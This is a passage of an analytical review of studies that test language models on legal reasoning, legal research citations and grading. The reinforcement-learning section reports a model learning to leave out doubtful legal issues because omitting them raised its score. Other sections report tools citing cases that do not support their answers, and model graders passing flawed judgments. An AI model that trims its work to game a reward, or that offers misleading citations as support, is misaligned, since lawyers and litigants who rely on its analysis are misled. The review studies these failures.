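To check the grading, Lee and colleagues hired seven Korean lawyers, who worked in two separate groups. Each group marked the same 44 responses, which involved 300 issues. Agreement between the two groups' scores was 0.87 (Krippendorff's alpha).

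This is much better agreement than the Thai examiners reached on the question about the good-faith exception, but the lawyers had an easier job. They only marked whether the response raised an issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion, and didn't have to judge how good an argument was. Half of the score also depends on the order alone, which is usually easy to check.

The stronger model graders, from OpenAI and Google, agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74. Lee and colleagues cite 0.67 as the usual minimum for reliable ratings, so some of these graders fall slightly short. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, scored only 0.20.

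The stronger graders mostly erred by giving credit when a response discussed a legal concept that was similar to the court's but not the same. They rarely withheld credit that the lawyers had given. Gemini-2.0-Flash, which produced the published scores, had this weakness too, so GPT-4.1's score of 5.71 is probably a little too high.

### Right on an issue for a wrong reason

Lee and colleagues count an issue as correct when the model reaches the court's conclusion on it, but a model can reach that conclusion for a wrong reason. Suppose a model writes that the death wasn't external because the person died at home. Where someone dies has nothing to do with the legal test, but the model would get full credit for the issue because its conclusion matches the court's.

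The narrower issues provide a partial check on the broader ones. But the narrowest issues are not divided further, so no one checks the reasons a model gives for its conclusions on them.

In a second case, a model reached the right broader conclusion without enough support. Korean law lets a creditor cancel a transaction as fraudulent if the debtor knew it would harm creditors. A company in debt settled what it owed to one creditor, which left less for the others, and another creditor sued. EXAONE-3.5-32B correctly concluded that the settlement was fraudulent but discussed only one of the three required conditions, while Gemini-2.5-Flash discussed all three. Both models earned credit for the broader conclusion, and Gemini earned more for the conditions that support it.

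Both models also got the final order wrong, because their answers required the creditor who had been paid to pay the plaintiff directly. Scoring only the orders would have given both models a zero.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem. When a grader adds up points for separate criteria, a response can earn points for one criterion despite failing another that the first depends on. The paper's remedy is to multiply the dependent criterion's points by 0.2, by default, for each strong prerequisite that the response fails. If the two conditions that EXAONE skipped counted as strong prerequisites, its conclusion about the settlement would keep 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of its points.

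Lv and colleagues trained two small models with this discount and tested them on tasks from legal practice. On a 100-point scale, the models scored about 7 points higher than when trained on a plain sum (75.2 against 68.4, and 76.9 against 69.5). Removing all credit after a failed prerequisite worked worse than the plain sum.

The same discount could be unfair in the insurance case, where showing that the event wasn't external is enough to dismiss the claim. A discount for legal issues would therefore have to depend on whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

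### Training a model on its issue scores

Lee and colleagues also used the LEGIT score for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same case and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This raised Gemma-3-4B's score from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of the much larger Gemma-3-27B. Different models graded the training answers and the final test, so the improvement isn't limited to one grader's scores.

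After training, the model got more orders right and decided more issues correctly, but it covered fewer issues, even though the score has no penalty for raising one. Lee and colleagues think the model learned to stick to straightforward issues because a mistake on a doubtful one can make the conclusions that depend on it wrong.

The formula shows how this could happen. Raising an issue with probability *q* of deciding it correctly adds (2 + 3*q*)/*N* points on average. If raising it also lowers the chance of a right order by *d*, it costs 5*d* points. The model gains from leaving the issue out when

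$$d > \frac{2 + 3q}{5N}$$

If the model has a 50% chance of deciding this issue correctly, the limit is 10 percentage points with seven issues and under 5 with 15. So in a complicated case, a model can raise its score by leaving out an issue that has even a small chance of leading it to the wrong order. A lawyer would want to know about that issue, especially if the other side might raise it.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues compare this with training on the order alone. The order-only model received 10 points for a right order and nothing for a wrong one, and it reached a LEGIT score of only 4.31. Surprisingly, it also got fewer orders right than the model trained on the full score. One possible reason is that the order-only reward is the same for all wrong answers, while the full score is higher for an answer that went wrong only at the last step. However, Lee and colleagues ran each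 kind of training only once, so luck could explain some of the difference.

Two experiments on Chinese law had similar results. Cai and colleagues trained a model to analyze civil cases. Rewarding only the outcome raised its score for the final judgment from 36.1 to 37.6, but lowered its scores for identifying the dispute and the statutes by 2.5 and 1.5 points. When they rewarded the structure of the reasoning instead, the judgment score rose further, to 38.5, and the statute score held steady, but the dispute score still fell.

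Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LegalEvolver*, rewarded a model for good legal searches as well as for right predictions in criminal cases. If a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it, a good search is about whether the victim meant to give up the phone, which separates fraud from theft. This raised the share of correct charges from 78.2% to 79.4% on one dataset and from 82.1% to 84.4% on another, compared with rewarding predictions alone. These gains are small, and better searches aren't the same as better reasoning.

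Giving a model relevant law to read improved all parts of the LEGIT score, including coverage. For Gemma-3-4B, ten statutes and cases found by a simple keyword search added about 0.4 points. The search found only about 4% of the sources the courts had cited, but some of the other sources it found may have been just as useful, because many Korean decisions state the same rule and a court cites only one or two of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that reading any relevant law may also prompt a model to reason more like a lawyer. If so, a model can do better after reading sources that don't support its conclusion.

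### GPT-5.4 on free-expression cases

In the 2026 study at the University of Copenhagen, Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of each case, as the European Court of Human Rights had summarized them, and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. The model had to decide whether the state had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Court's test has four steps:

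1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

Without an interference, there is no violation. An interference is a violation if it fails any of the last three steps.

Raina and colleagues used three prompts. One gave no guidance about the test, one contained a legal expert's description of the four steps, and one contained a strategy that GPT-5.4 had derived from the Court's official guide. The table shows the law students' average comprehensiveness ratings (out of 5) and the accuracy of the predictions.

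| Prompt | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.95 | 0.82 |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 0.77 |
| Strategy from the guide | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| Always answering "violation" | – | 0.77 |

GPT-5.4's reasoning was most comprehensive with the expert's prompt, but its accuracy was no better. It got 17 of the 22 cases right with that prompt, 17 with another, and 18 with the prompt that gave no guidance. A difference of one case, or 4.5 points, is too small to show that the expert's prompt reduced accuracy. With 17 of 22 cases right, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 90%.

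The expert's prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, also contains a serious mistake. Step 4 reverses the Court's test by telling the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary and no violation if it wasn't. In at least one case, GPT-5.4 found the interference unnecessary and predicted a violation anyway, as the Court's test requires. It apparently relied on legal information from its training instead of the rule in the prompt. If it followed the reversed rule in any other case, that could have affected the prompt's accuracy.

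### Why lopsided outcomes make accuracy uninformative

The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a model that always predicts a violation gets 77% right without reading any of them. A model that reads the cases well could have the same accuracy. In the table below, all three models get 17 cases right. Balanced accuracy, which LegalBench uses, gives both outcomes equal weight.

| Model | Right on 17 violations | Right on 5 non-violations | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
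|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "violation" | 17 | 0 | 77% | 50% |
| Makes mistakes both ways | 14 | 3 | 77% | 71% |
| Finds every non-violation | 12 | 5 | 77% | 85% |

GPT-5.4 was probably closest to the first row, since Raina and colleagues list a bias toward predicting violations among its recurring failures.

A right verdict is also weak evidence of good reasoning when one outcome is so common. Suppose a model that reasons well gets 85% of such cases right, and one that always answers "violation" gets 77%. A right verdict is then only about 1.1 times as likely from the first model as from the second. If the cases were evenly split, the second model would get only 50% right, and a right verdict would be 1.7 times as likely from the first.

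Larger sets of the Court's cases are even more lopsided. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, collected 15,221 cases with a violation and only 1,573 without one. They also found that only 652 of the 3,549 cases labeled as non-violations in an earlier dataset's training set were real ones. The Court had declared most of the rest inadmissible.

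A test set with equal numbers of each outcome removes the advantage of always answering "violation", but a model can still do well on it without legal reasoning. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested models on 200 evenly split cases. The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability of violation to a randomly chosen violation case than to a randomly chosen non-violation case. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 83% of the time and GPT-5.5 85%. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies scored 84%.

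The word-frequency model had learned from 9,000 labeled cases and the language models hadn't, so the language models may still understand the cases better. But the word-frequency model's results show that the wording of the facts contains enough clues to predict many outcomes. The Court itself writes the summary of the facts, which may make those clues stronger.

Namazov and colleagues trained a small classifier on evenly split cases, where it reached an F1 score of 0.77, and used two techniques to extract the passages behind its predictions. A legal expert then read the extracts from ten cases with violations. The extracts neither supported the outcome nor were sufficient to establish it in nine of the ten cases with one technique, and in seven with the other. Many were meaningless fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an". These results may be partly due to the techniques, which can cut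 a sentence off just before an important fact.

Older results are hard to compare for the same reason. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), a 2016 study predicted the Court's decisions with 79% accuracy on 584 evenly split cases. Guessing would get about 50% on those cases, so 79% was well above the baseline, while GPT-5.4's 77% exactly matched the baseline for the cases it was tested on. Later researchers got lower accuracy when they applied similar methods to more cases.

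### Where GPT-5.4's analysis was weakest

Even without guidance, GPT-5.4 covered most steps of the test in nearly every answer. It most often left out lawfulness, which was missing from about 10% of the unguided answers according to the law students and about 18% according to the model graders.

The students found the analysis of necessity weakest under all three prompts. This step usually requires the most judgment, because the Court has to weigh the reasons for an interference against its effects. GPT-5.4 didn't make up references to the facts, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13.

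In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had mailed to him. He said they contained exercises for his injured ankle and materials for a course. The Court found no violation. It accepted that checking large numbers of printouts for hidden messages could overwhelm the staff, and noted that prisoners had other ways to get books.

GPT-5.4 predicted a violation under all three prompts. Its argument was that the prison should have examined the contents of the printouts instead of rejecting them as a category. This is a respectable argument, and a Turkish judge had accepted it for the first batch. But the model gave little weight to the burden on the prison, and its analysis of necessity got a low rating of 2.

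GPT-5.4 also failed to follow the expert's steps. At step 2, it wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful. Under the prompt's instructions, that finding should have led it to stop and predict a violation, but it continued through the remaining steps without reaching a firm conclusion. The Court didn't have this difficulty because neither side disputed that the interference had a legal basis. GPT-5.4 had no access to this information because its input didn't include the parties' arguments.

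### How far to trust the ratings

Three model graders, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated the same answers. They ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students did, but their ratings of individual answers correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33 for comprehensiveness). The model graders agreed better with one another (an alpha of 0.41). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a way of judging that differs from people's, and so can't replace human graders.

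That may be true, but the students' own ratings are too noisy to show it clearly. Their alpha for comprehensiveness was only 0.09. Their ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but this would often happen by chance because nearly all the ratings were close to the top of the scale.

If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's ratings, the reliability of the average of three is (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. Even a perfect grader could then expect a correlation with that average of at most the square root of 0.23, or about 0.48, which makes GPT-5.5's 0.33 look less bad.

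### Whether the two studies conflict

Noisy ratings may be one reason Raina and colleagues found almost no correlation between comprehensiveness and right predictions. The small number of cases is a bigger problem. No two prompts gave different verdicts in more than one case, and the two guided prompts got the same number right, so those two must have given the same verdict in every case. All the wrong predictions therefore came from the same five cases, and the correlation depends on how the ratings for those five compare with the ratings for the other 17.

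Even if the 60 rated answers had been independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. Because they came from so few cases, the real range is wider. The study can't rule out a moderate link between good reasoning and correct predictions.

Its answers also varied less. They all came from one strong model and dealt with one article of the Convention, whereas LEGIT's came from twelve models, some of them very weak, and covered many kinds of cases. A correlation is much easier to find when answers range from very poor to excellent.

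The main difference, though, is how the researchers measured reasoning. GPT-5.4's answer in *Tergek* with the expert's prompt covered all four steps and agreed with the Court on two of them, interference and legitimate aim. Under LEGIT's scoring, it would get 2 points for coverage, 1.5 for its conclusions and nothing for the verdict. If all the free-expression answers were scored this way, higher reasoning scores would probably be strongly linked to right verdicts, because the conclusions at the four steps determine the verdict. A model that agrees with the Court at every step can't get the verdict wrong unless it contradicts itself.

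Comprehensiveness is more like LEGIT's coverage, and both studies show that discussing more of the law doesn't necessarily make a model's verdicts more accurate. After Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, it covered fewer issues but got more orders right. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the expert's steps, which made its analyses more comprehensive but didn't increase the number of verdicts it got right.

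Neither study gives the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning, since Lee and colleagues didn't check the reasons for each conclusion and the students didn't count errors. Raina and colleagues have released their ratings, so one could at least count how many right verdicts came with a poor analysis of necessity. But each prompt produced only 17 or 18 right verdicts, and most of them are "violation", which GPT-5.4 might have predicted anyway.

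## Arguments and citations written for a given conclusion

A model predicting a judgment has to work out which side won. Lawyers usually start with their client's side and look for the best support for it. When a prompt likewise gives a model its conclusion, graders can mark only the support the model offers.

That support is often poor. In *COURTREASONER*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) had lawyers and paralegals grade legal arguments by AI research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The graders found invalid arguments in more than 60% of the outputs and irrelevant citations in more than 53%. Commercial legal research tools can answer a question correctly but cite a case that doesn't support the answer.

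### Fifty opinions and a side to argue

Han and colleagues started with 50 published US court opinions. An annotator picked one legal issue from each opinion, and GPT-4o turned the court's opening paragraph on that issue into a question. An agent then received the question, the case's background and facts, and the side to argue, and had to write the court's reasoning.

In one case, a Nebraska college had dismissed a tenured professor, and a district court had upheld the dismissal. The question was whether a state law that extends the time for appeal applied to that court's decision. The agents could have found the original opinion online, so the prompt included an instruction not to cite it or any later decision.

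The graders gave each output three scores from 0 to 4:

- **Citation relevance:** do the cited cases bear on the question?
- **Constraint extraction:** does the output correctly state the conditions that a cited case sets for its rule?
- **Argument validity:** do the arguments show that the facts meet those conditions?

A score of 3 for citation relevance means that about half of the cited cases are only remotely relevant. For argument validity, a 3 means that most arguments are valid, with minor gaps, and a 2 means that several are invalid or missing.

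GPT-4o Deep Research, an agent from OpenAI, did best overall. These are its average scores.

| What the agent had to do | Citation relevance | Constraint extraction | Argument validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue the winning side with all the facts | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Same, without the most important fact | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Same, without the second most important fact | 3.06 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
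| Same, without the least important fact | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Argue the losing side | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

In the first row, the agent's conclusion always matches the court's, so the share of outputs counted as flawed depends only on how strictly one judges the reasoning. About 79% are flawed if minor gaps count (an argument validity score below 4), and about 12% if only serious problems do (a score of 2 or less).

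The 60% figure has the same problem. Han and colleagues don't explain which outputs they counted as containing invalid arguments. Across all agents and tasks, somewhat under half of the outputs scored 2 or less on argument validity, and more than 80% scored below 4. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

GPT-4o sorted the graders' comments into types of error. The most common were factual errors and quotations without a citation (24% each), followed by circular reasoning (20%). In one output, the agent correctly wrote that gross negligence and willful or wanton misconduct mean the same thing in South Dakota, but cited no authority. In another case, OpenAI's o3 discussed whether a judgment the parties had agreed to was enforceable, although the court had no power to review such a judgment on appeal.

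Pairs of graders agreed on argument validity between 67% and 89% of the time, depending on the agent and the task. They agreed on 76% of GPT-4o's winning-side arguments, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two thirds of those arguments scored 3. If agreement means giving the same score, two graders assigning scores at random in the same proportions would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa for the actual graders would then be only about 0.5.

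### Deleting a fact from the case

Han and colleagues tested whether the agents were reasoning from the facts or repeating opinions they had seen. An annotator ranked the facts of each case by how much they had influenced the court, then deleted one, and the agent had to argue for the same side without it. If the agent understood why the court ruled as it did, it should need a new argument when an important fact is missing, but its argument should barely change when a trivial one is.

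GPT-4o's argument validity fell from 3.08 to 2.65 without the most important fact, and almost as far, to 2.69, without the least important one. This could mean that the agent builds its arguments mostly from general legal material, and that they depend little on which facts it has.

The experiment is too small to establish that. Han and colleagues describe 50 outputs with all the facts and 15 for each deletion, but the published percentages fit about 24 and 16 or 17, respectively. With so few outputs, the true difference between deleting the most and the least important fact could plausibly be as large as 0.7 points in either direction, which is more than the whole drop. The share of outputs with a perfect 4 even rose from 21% to 31% when the least important fact was deleted.

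The prompts also differed, because after a deletion the agent had to avoid reusing the court's own method. That instruction could have lowered all three scores by a similar amount. If it did, the score after deleting the least important fact is the better baseline. Deleting the most important fact instead gave a score only 0.04 points lower.

Even a much larger experiment of this kind would not settle the question, because the scores measure how good an argument is, not whether it changed. An agent would keep its score if it found a new and equally valid argument, and might also keep it if it wrote the same general argument both times.

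A low score isn't always the agent's fault either. Suppose a court dismissed a claim on an accident policy because an existing illness had caused the death. If an annotator deletes the illness from the facts, the insurer may have no valid argument left. The agent should then say so, but the prompt requires an argument.

Sadhu and colleagues could check whether the verdict changed when they swapped the legal authority in a prompt. Here the prompt fixes the verdict, so researchers would have to compare the arguments instead, for example by counting how many of the original citations and conditions remain after the deletion. Han and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

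Google's Gemini Deep Research came closer to the expected pattern. Its argument validity averaged 2.17 without either of the two most important facts and 2.60 without the least important one. But the 2.60 average comes from only five outputs, one of which scored 0.

### Arguing for the losing side

GPT-4o's scores were lowest when it had to argue against the court's decision. Some of this is expected, since the losing side often has less law in its favor. Nobody graded lawyers on the same task, so it isn't clear how much their scores would have dropped.

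The published percentages match a total of only 12 losing-side outputs, though the paper describes 50. Two of the 12 scored 0 on each measure, including argument validity. They were probably the same two outputs each time, because the rubric gives an output 0 on every measure if it cites no cases. Without those two, argument validity averages 2.70, about the same as after a deletion, so the drop to 2.25 comes largely from them. However, none of the losing-side arguments earned a 4.

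### Models as graders of the arguments

Han and colleagues also had five models grade the outputs with the same rubric. They consider Claude 3.7 the most consistent with the human graders. The rank correlation between Claude's and the human graders' scores for argument validity was 0.81 on GPT-4o's losing-side arguments but 0 on the winning-side arguments.

The difference probably arises partly because most winning-side arguments scored 3, which leaves little to rank, while the losing-side scores ranged from 0 to 3. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other four models had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.52 on the same losing-side arguments. Also, the 0.81 is based on 12 outputs, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.95.

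On the winning-side arguments, none of the five models had a correlation above 0.29, which is too low to distinguish from zero with about 24 outputs. Claude could apparently recognize an argument that had failed badly, but there is no good evidence that any model could tell a sound argument from one with a few gaps.

### Right answers that cite the wrong case

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools, which search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. The researchers graded answers and citations separately.

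They call a response correct if it is relevant and contains no false statement. A correct response is grounded if its key statements cite legal sources that apply and support them. It is ungrounded if key statements have no citation, and misgrounded if a key statement cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply.

For example, a response that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. It is also grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognized the right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

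Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing the results. Some questions came from bar exam practice material, while others concerned recent changes in the law or contained a false premise. The researchers read every response. A colleague regraded 48 of them without seeing the first grades and agreed 85% of the time (a kappa of 0.77).

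They count a response as accurate if it is correct and grounded, as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts. The last column leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
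| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 63 | 17 | 46 |
| GPT-4, without a database | 49 | 8 | 43 | 47 |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave no complete answer.

Misgrounded responses are correct answers with bad support, but the published rates combine them with incorrect answers. Anywhere from zero to 21% of Lexis+ AI's correct answers could therefore have a misleading citation, and from zero to 44% of Westlaw's. Magesh and colleagues have released part of their graded data, so someone could count the misgrounded responses in it.

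A quick check would miss many of the errors. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*. The case is real and on topic, but it overruled the decision that the rule came from. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, a lawyer relied on that promise and was fined $3,500 by a court.

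Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case but left out the citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removes citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, readers have no citation to check for the statements most likely to be false.

The rates are old, since the researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024. They also deliberately chose hard questions, so the tools may make fewer errors in ordinary use. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes another objection, that an early version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns both, had refused the researchers access to the main tool three times. It then granted access, and the main tool was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated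 about twice as often.

A newer comparison by Vals AI is much more favorable to the industry. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both legal and general AI products did more accurate research than lawyers. But neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so the comparison doesn't update the rates above.

### Judging statements by their legal warrant

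Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a more detailed standard. They would check every statement that could affect what a user does, and ask whether the law warrants it. A statement has legal warrant if the authority behind it

- exists,
- supports the statement,
- applies to the user's jurisdiction and circumstances,
- is still current, and
- has the status that the answer gives it (a dissent, for instance, isn't binding law).

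Suppose someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day deadline. The rule is real and covers appeal deadlines, but another part of it allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who believed the model might give up on day 40, when they could still appeal.

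If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer with the same citation would have been right, just as the wrong $100,000 threshold gave the right verdict in Ana's case.

Taranukhin and Shwartz use seven labels for how well a source supports a statement. The 30-day rule gets "partial support" because it supports only the narrower statement that ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days. Other labels cover sources that contradict the statement, don't address it or don't apply, and questions on which the law is unsettled.

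They tried the labels on 18 answers to six questions, which yielded 42 pairs of a statement and a source. They wrote all the answers themselves, so the trial shows how the labels work but not how often models fail. They say the proposal would matter less if warrant labels rarely changed the results of existing measures on real answers. They estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

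Checking statements one at a time could still miss bad reasoning. In one of the flawed rationales for Ana's case, the reason given for "no jurisdiction" was that the parties were from different states. Its premises are true and the statute supports its conclusion, so each statement could pass on its own.

### When the right authority is missing

A person who needs support for a given statement may not find any. In *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), models read a passage from a court opinion that was missing the court's description of a cited case. They had to pick the right description from five options or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

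The six text-generating models still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those items. Demir used mostly small, inexpensive models at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models may do this less often. The models also couldn't look up the cited case, which a lawyer would do.

Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong description in only 30% of the items that had no right one, but it answered "none" for 26% of the items that had one. Wrong citations from the best text-generating model were halved when its answers were accepted only if a second model of this type agreed.

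Courts also see real authorities cited for points they don't support. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include this mistake.

It isn't clear that newer models cite more reliably. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes fairly consistent improvement from one generation to the next. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight ChatGPT models on the same 92 drafting tasks and found that progress had reversed. The share of fabricated citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% with the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. These rates include only cases that don't exist or whose name and reference don't match, not real cases that don't support the point.

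### What it takes to check a brief

One could reply that lawyers do this too. They argue for whichever side hires them, and nobody reads a brief as an account of how its author reached the conclusion. On this view, faithfulness hardly matters here as long as the support is good, and a reader can check the support however fluent the writing is.

This reply is reasonable, and the warrant proposal allows for it. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that an argument can be warranted even if it loses, but it must state the current law accurately, present any proposed change in the law as an argument, and disclose opposing authority.

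But the checking takes a lot of work. For each citation, someone has to

1. confirm that the case exists and that any quotation appears on the cited page,
2. read enough of it to separate what the court decided from what the parties argued,
3. find out whether a later decision or statute has changed the law,
4. decide whether the case binds the court that will hear the dispute,
5. compare the conditions of its rule with the facts in the record, and
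6. search for contrary cases that the brief leaves out.

Magesh and colleagues found tools making mistakes that each of the middle steps would catch. For example, Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

Han and colleagues spent about 300 expert hours on 292 outputs, or roughly an hour each. Spending that long on each output cancels most of the time saved by having a model write the argument. A lawyer who already knows the area would need less time, but would also need the model less.

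Models can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and added model-written summaries of cases, many of them false. An agent built on GPT-5, which took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, found 84% of the errors, including 83% of the misrepresented holdings but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score of 55% implies that about 41% of its warnings were right. Real briefs probably contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

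Someone also has to be able to check. Liu and colleagues note that when the person who files a brief doesn't check it, the opposing lawyer, the court's clerks and the judge have to. People who represent themselves often can't check because they don't subscribe to a commercial legal database. Finding missing contrary cases is the hardest part to do alone. In court, the opponent has a strong reason to look for them, but a person who asks a research tool a question at home has no opponent to do this.

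Even a careful check shows only that an argument is good, which is weak evidence for a conclusion that somebody chose in advance. On validity, 67% of GPT-4o's arguments for the winning side scored exactly 3, the same share as for the losing side. A reader who saw one argument with that score would learn nothing about which side the court favored. To learn more, the reader would have to ask for the best argument on each side and compare them.

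## Whether a model grader notices a wrong reason behind a right answer

The model graders described so far made mistakes in both directions, sometimes flagging sound legal reasoning and sometimes passing flawed reasoning.

Models can often tell that a right answer has a bad explanation when the flaw is blatant or someone asks about it directly. They seem much less reliable with realistic legal writing. In a Polish exam, GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and still awarded 85 to 90 points to judgments that the official examiners had given 8 to 37.

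### Models that judge their own deliberate mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models answer questions correctly but give wrong explanations, presented as if they were right. In the prompt's example, the answer to 2 + 2 is 4, and the explanation is that adding two and two gives five. Each model was then shown the question and its own response again and had to say whether the answer was right but the reasoning "incorrect or misleading".

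The questions came from two general benchmarks (MMLU and BBH) and three that cover medicine, finance and professional work. MMLU includes law questions, but Mancoridis and Hitzig don't report separate results for law.

On average, the models answered yes 79% of the time. GPT-4o always did, Gemini 3 Pro did in 95% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 67% and GPT-5 in 47%. Judging by the standard errors, most of these figures are based on about 20 to 50 answers each.

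Three other tests used the same method with different combinations of answer and reasoning.

| What the model writes first | How often it later agrees that it did so |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasoning | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% |

In six other tests, the models wrote examples or properties of a concept and then checked them. They agreed with themselves 80% to 96% of the time. They did slightly worse at confirming that the reasoning behind a right answer was wrong than on any of these tests.

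The 79% is only a rough detection rate, because a model that answers no may have either missed the flaw or failed to write a flawed explanation in the first place. Either could explain GPT-5's 47%. Mancoridis and Hitzig audited 200 outputs for whether they followed the format instructions, but didn't check whether the explanations were wrong.

A model that tends to say yes would also do well, because "yes" is the consistent answer in all four tests. Measuring detection would require asking the same question about sound explanations as well and counting the false alarms. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a habit of agreeing.

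The test is easier than ordinary grading in two ways. The prompt tells the model which kind of flaw to look for, while a grader of legal essays usually gets a general request for a mark. The multiple-choice questions also include only those the model had already answered correctly, whereas an essay grader may not know the law.

Incomplete explanations resemble the conclusory ones that LegalBench's grader failed, so the 46% for incomplete reasoning would be alarming if it were reliable. But the prompt's example of an incomplete explanation is wrong. It asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig write that one would also have to rule out 5. However, every number from 2 to 24 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is prime, so the explanation is complete. If the models wrote explanations like this one, the evaluator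 was right not to call them incomplete.

The "dilemma" of the title is that a model can agree with itself and still be unreliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the 215 physician-confirmed medical mistakes in their comparison. It covered only about ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own reasoning as evidence that the reasoning is good.

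### GPT-4o as an examiner in Poland

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. In the written part, candidates get two hours to write a judgment. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

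In the exam case, a public buyer rejected a company's bid because a document was incomplete. According to the official solution, the company should win because Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask for the missing material first.

The official committee marked the models' judgments. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark them, using criteria from the committee's documents and a twelve-point summary of the correct analysis.

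| Author of the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30), committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish open-weight model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

Claude's judgment is the clearest example of a right answer with wrong reasons. The committee found its result largely correct, but the judgment misapplied several provisions, cited articles that don't exist and contradicted itself. GPT-4o gave it the highest mark of the three and wrote that its legal provisions were "correctly referenced".

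GPT-4o's grading of Bielik's judgment shows that a grader can detect a wrong rule without recognizing that it matters. GPT-4o flagged that the judgment discussed Article 107(3), which restricts adding documents later, when it should have considered Article 107(2). The company should have won under Article 107(2), but GPT-4o called the error "a minor discrepancy" and took off two of the 30 points.

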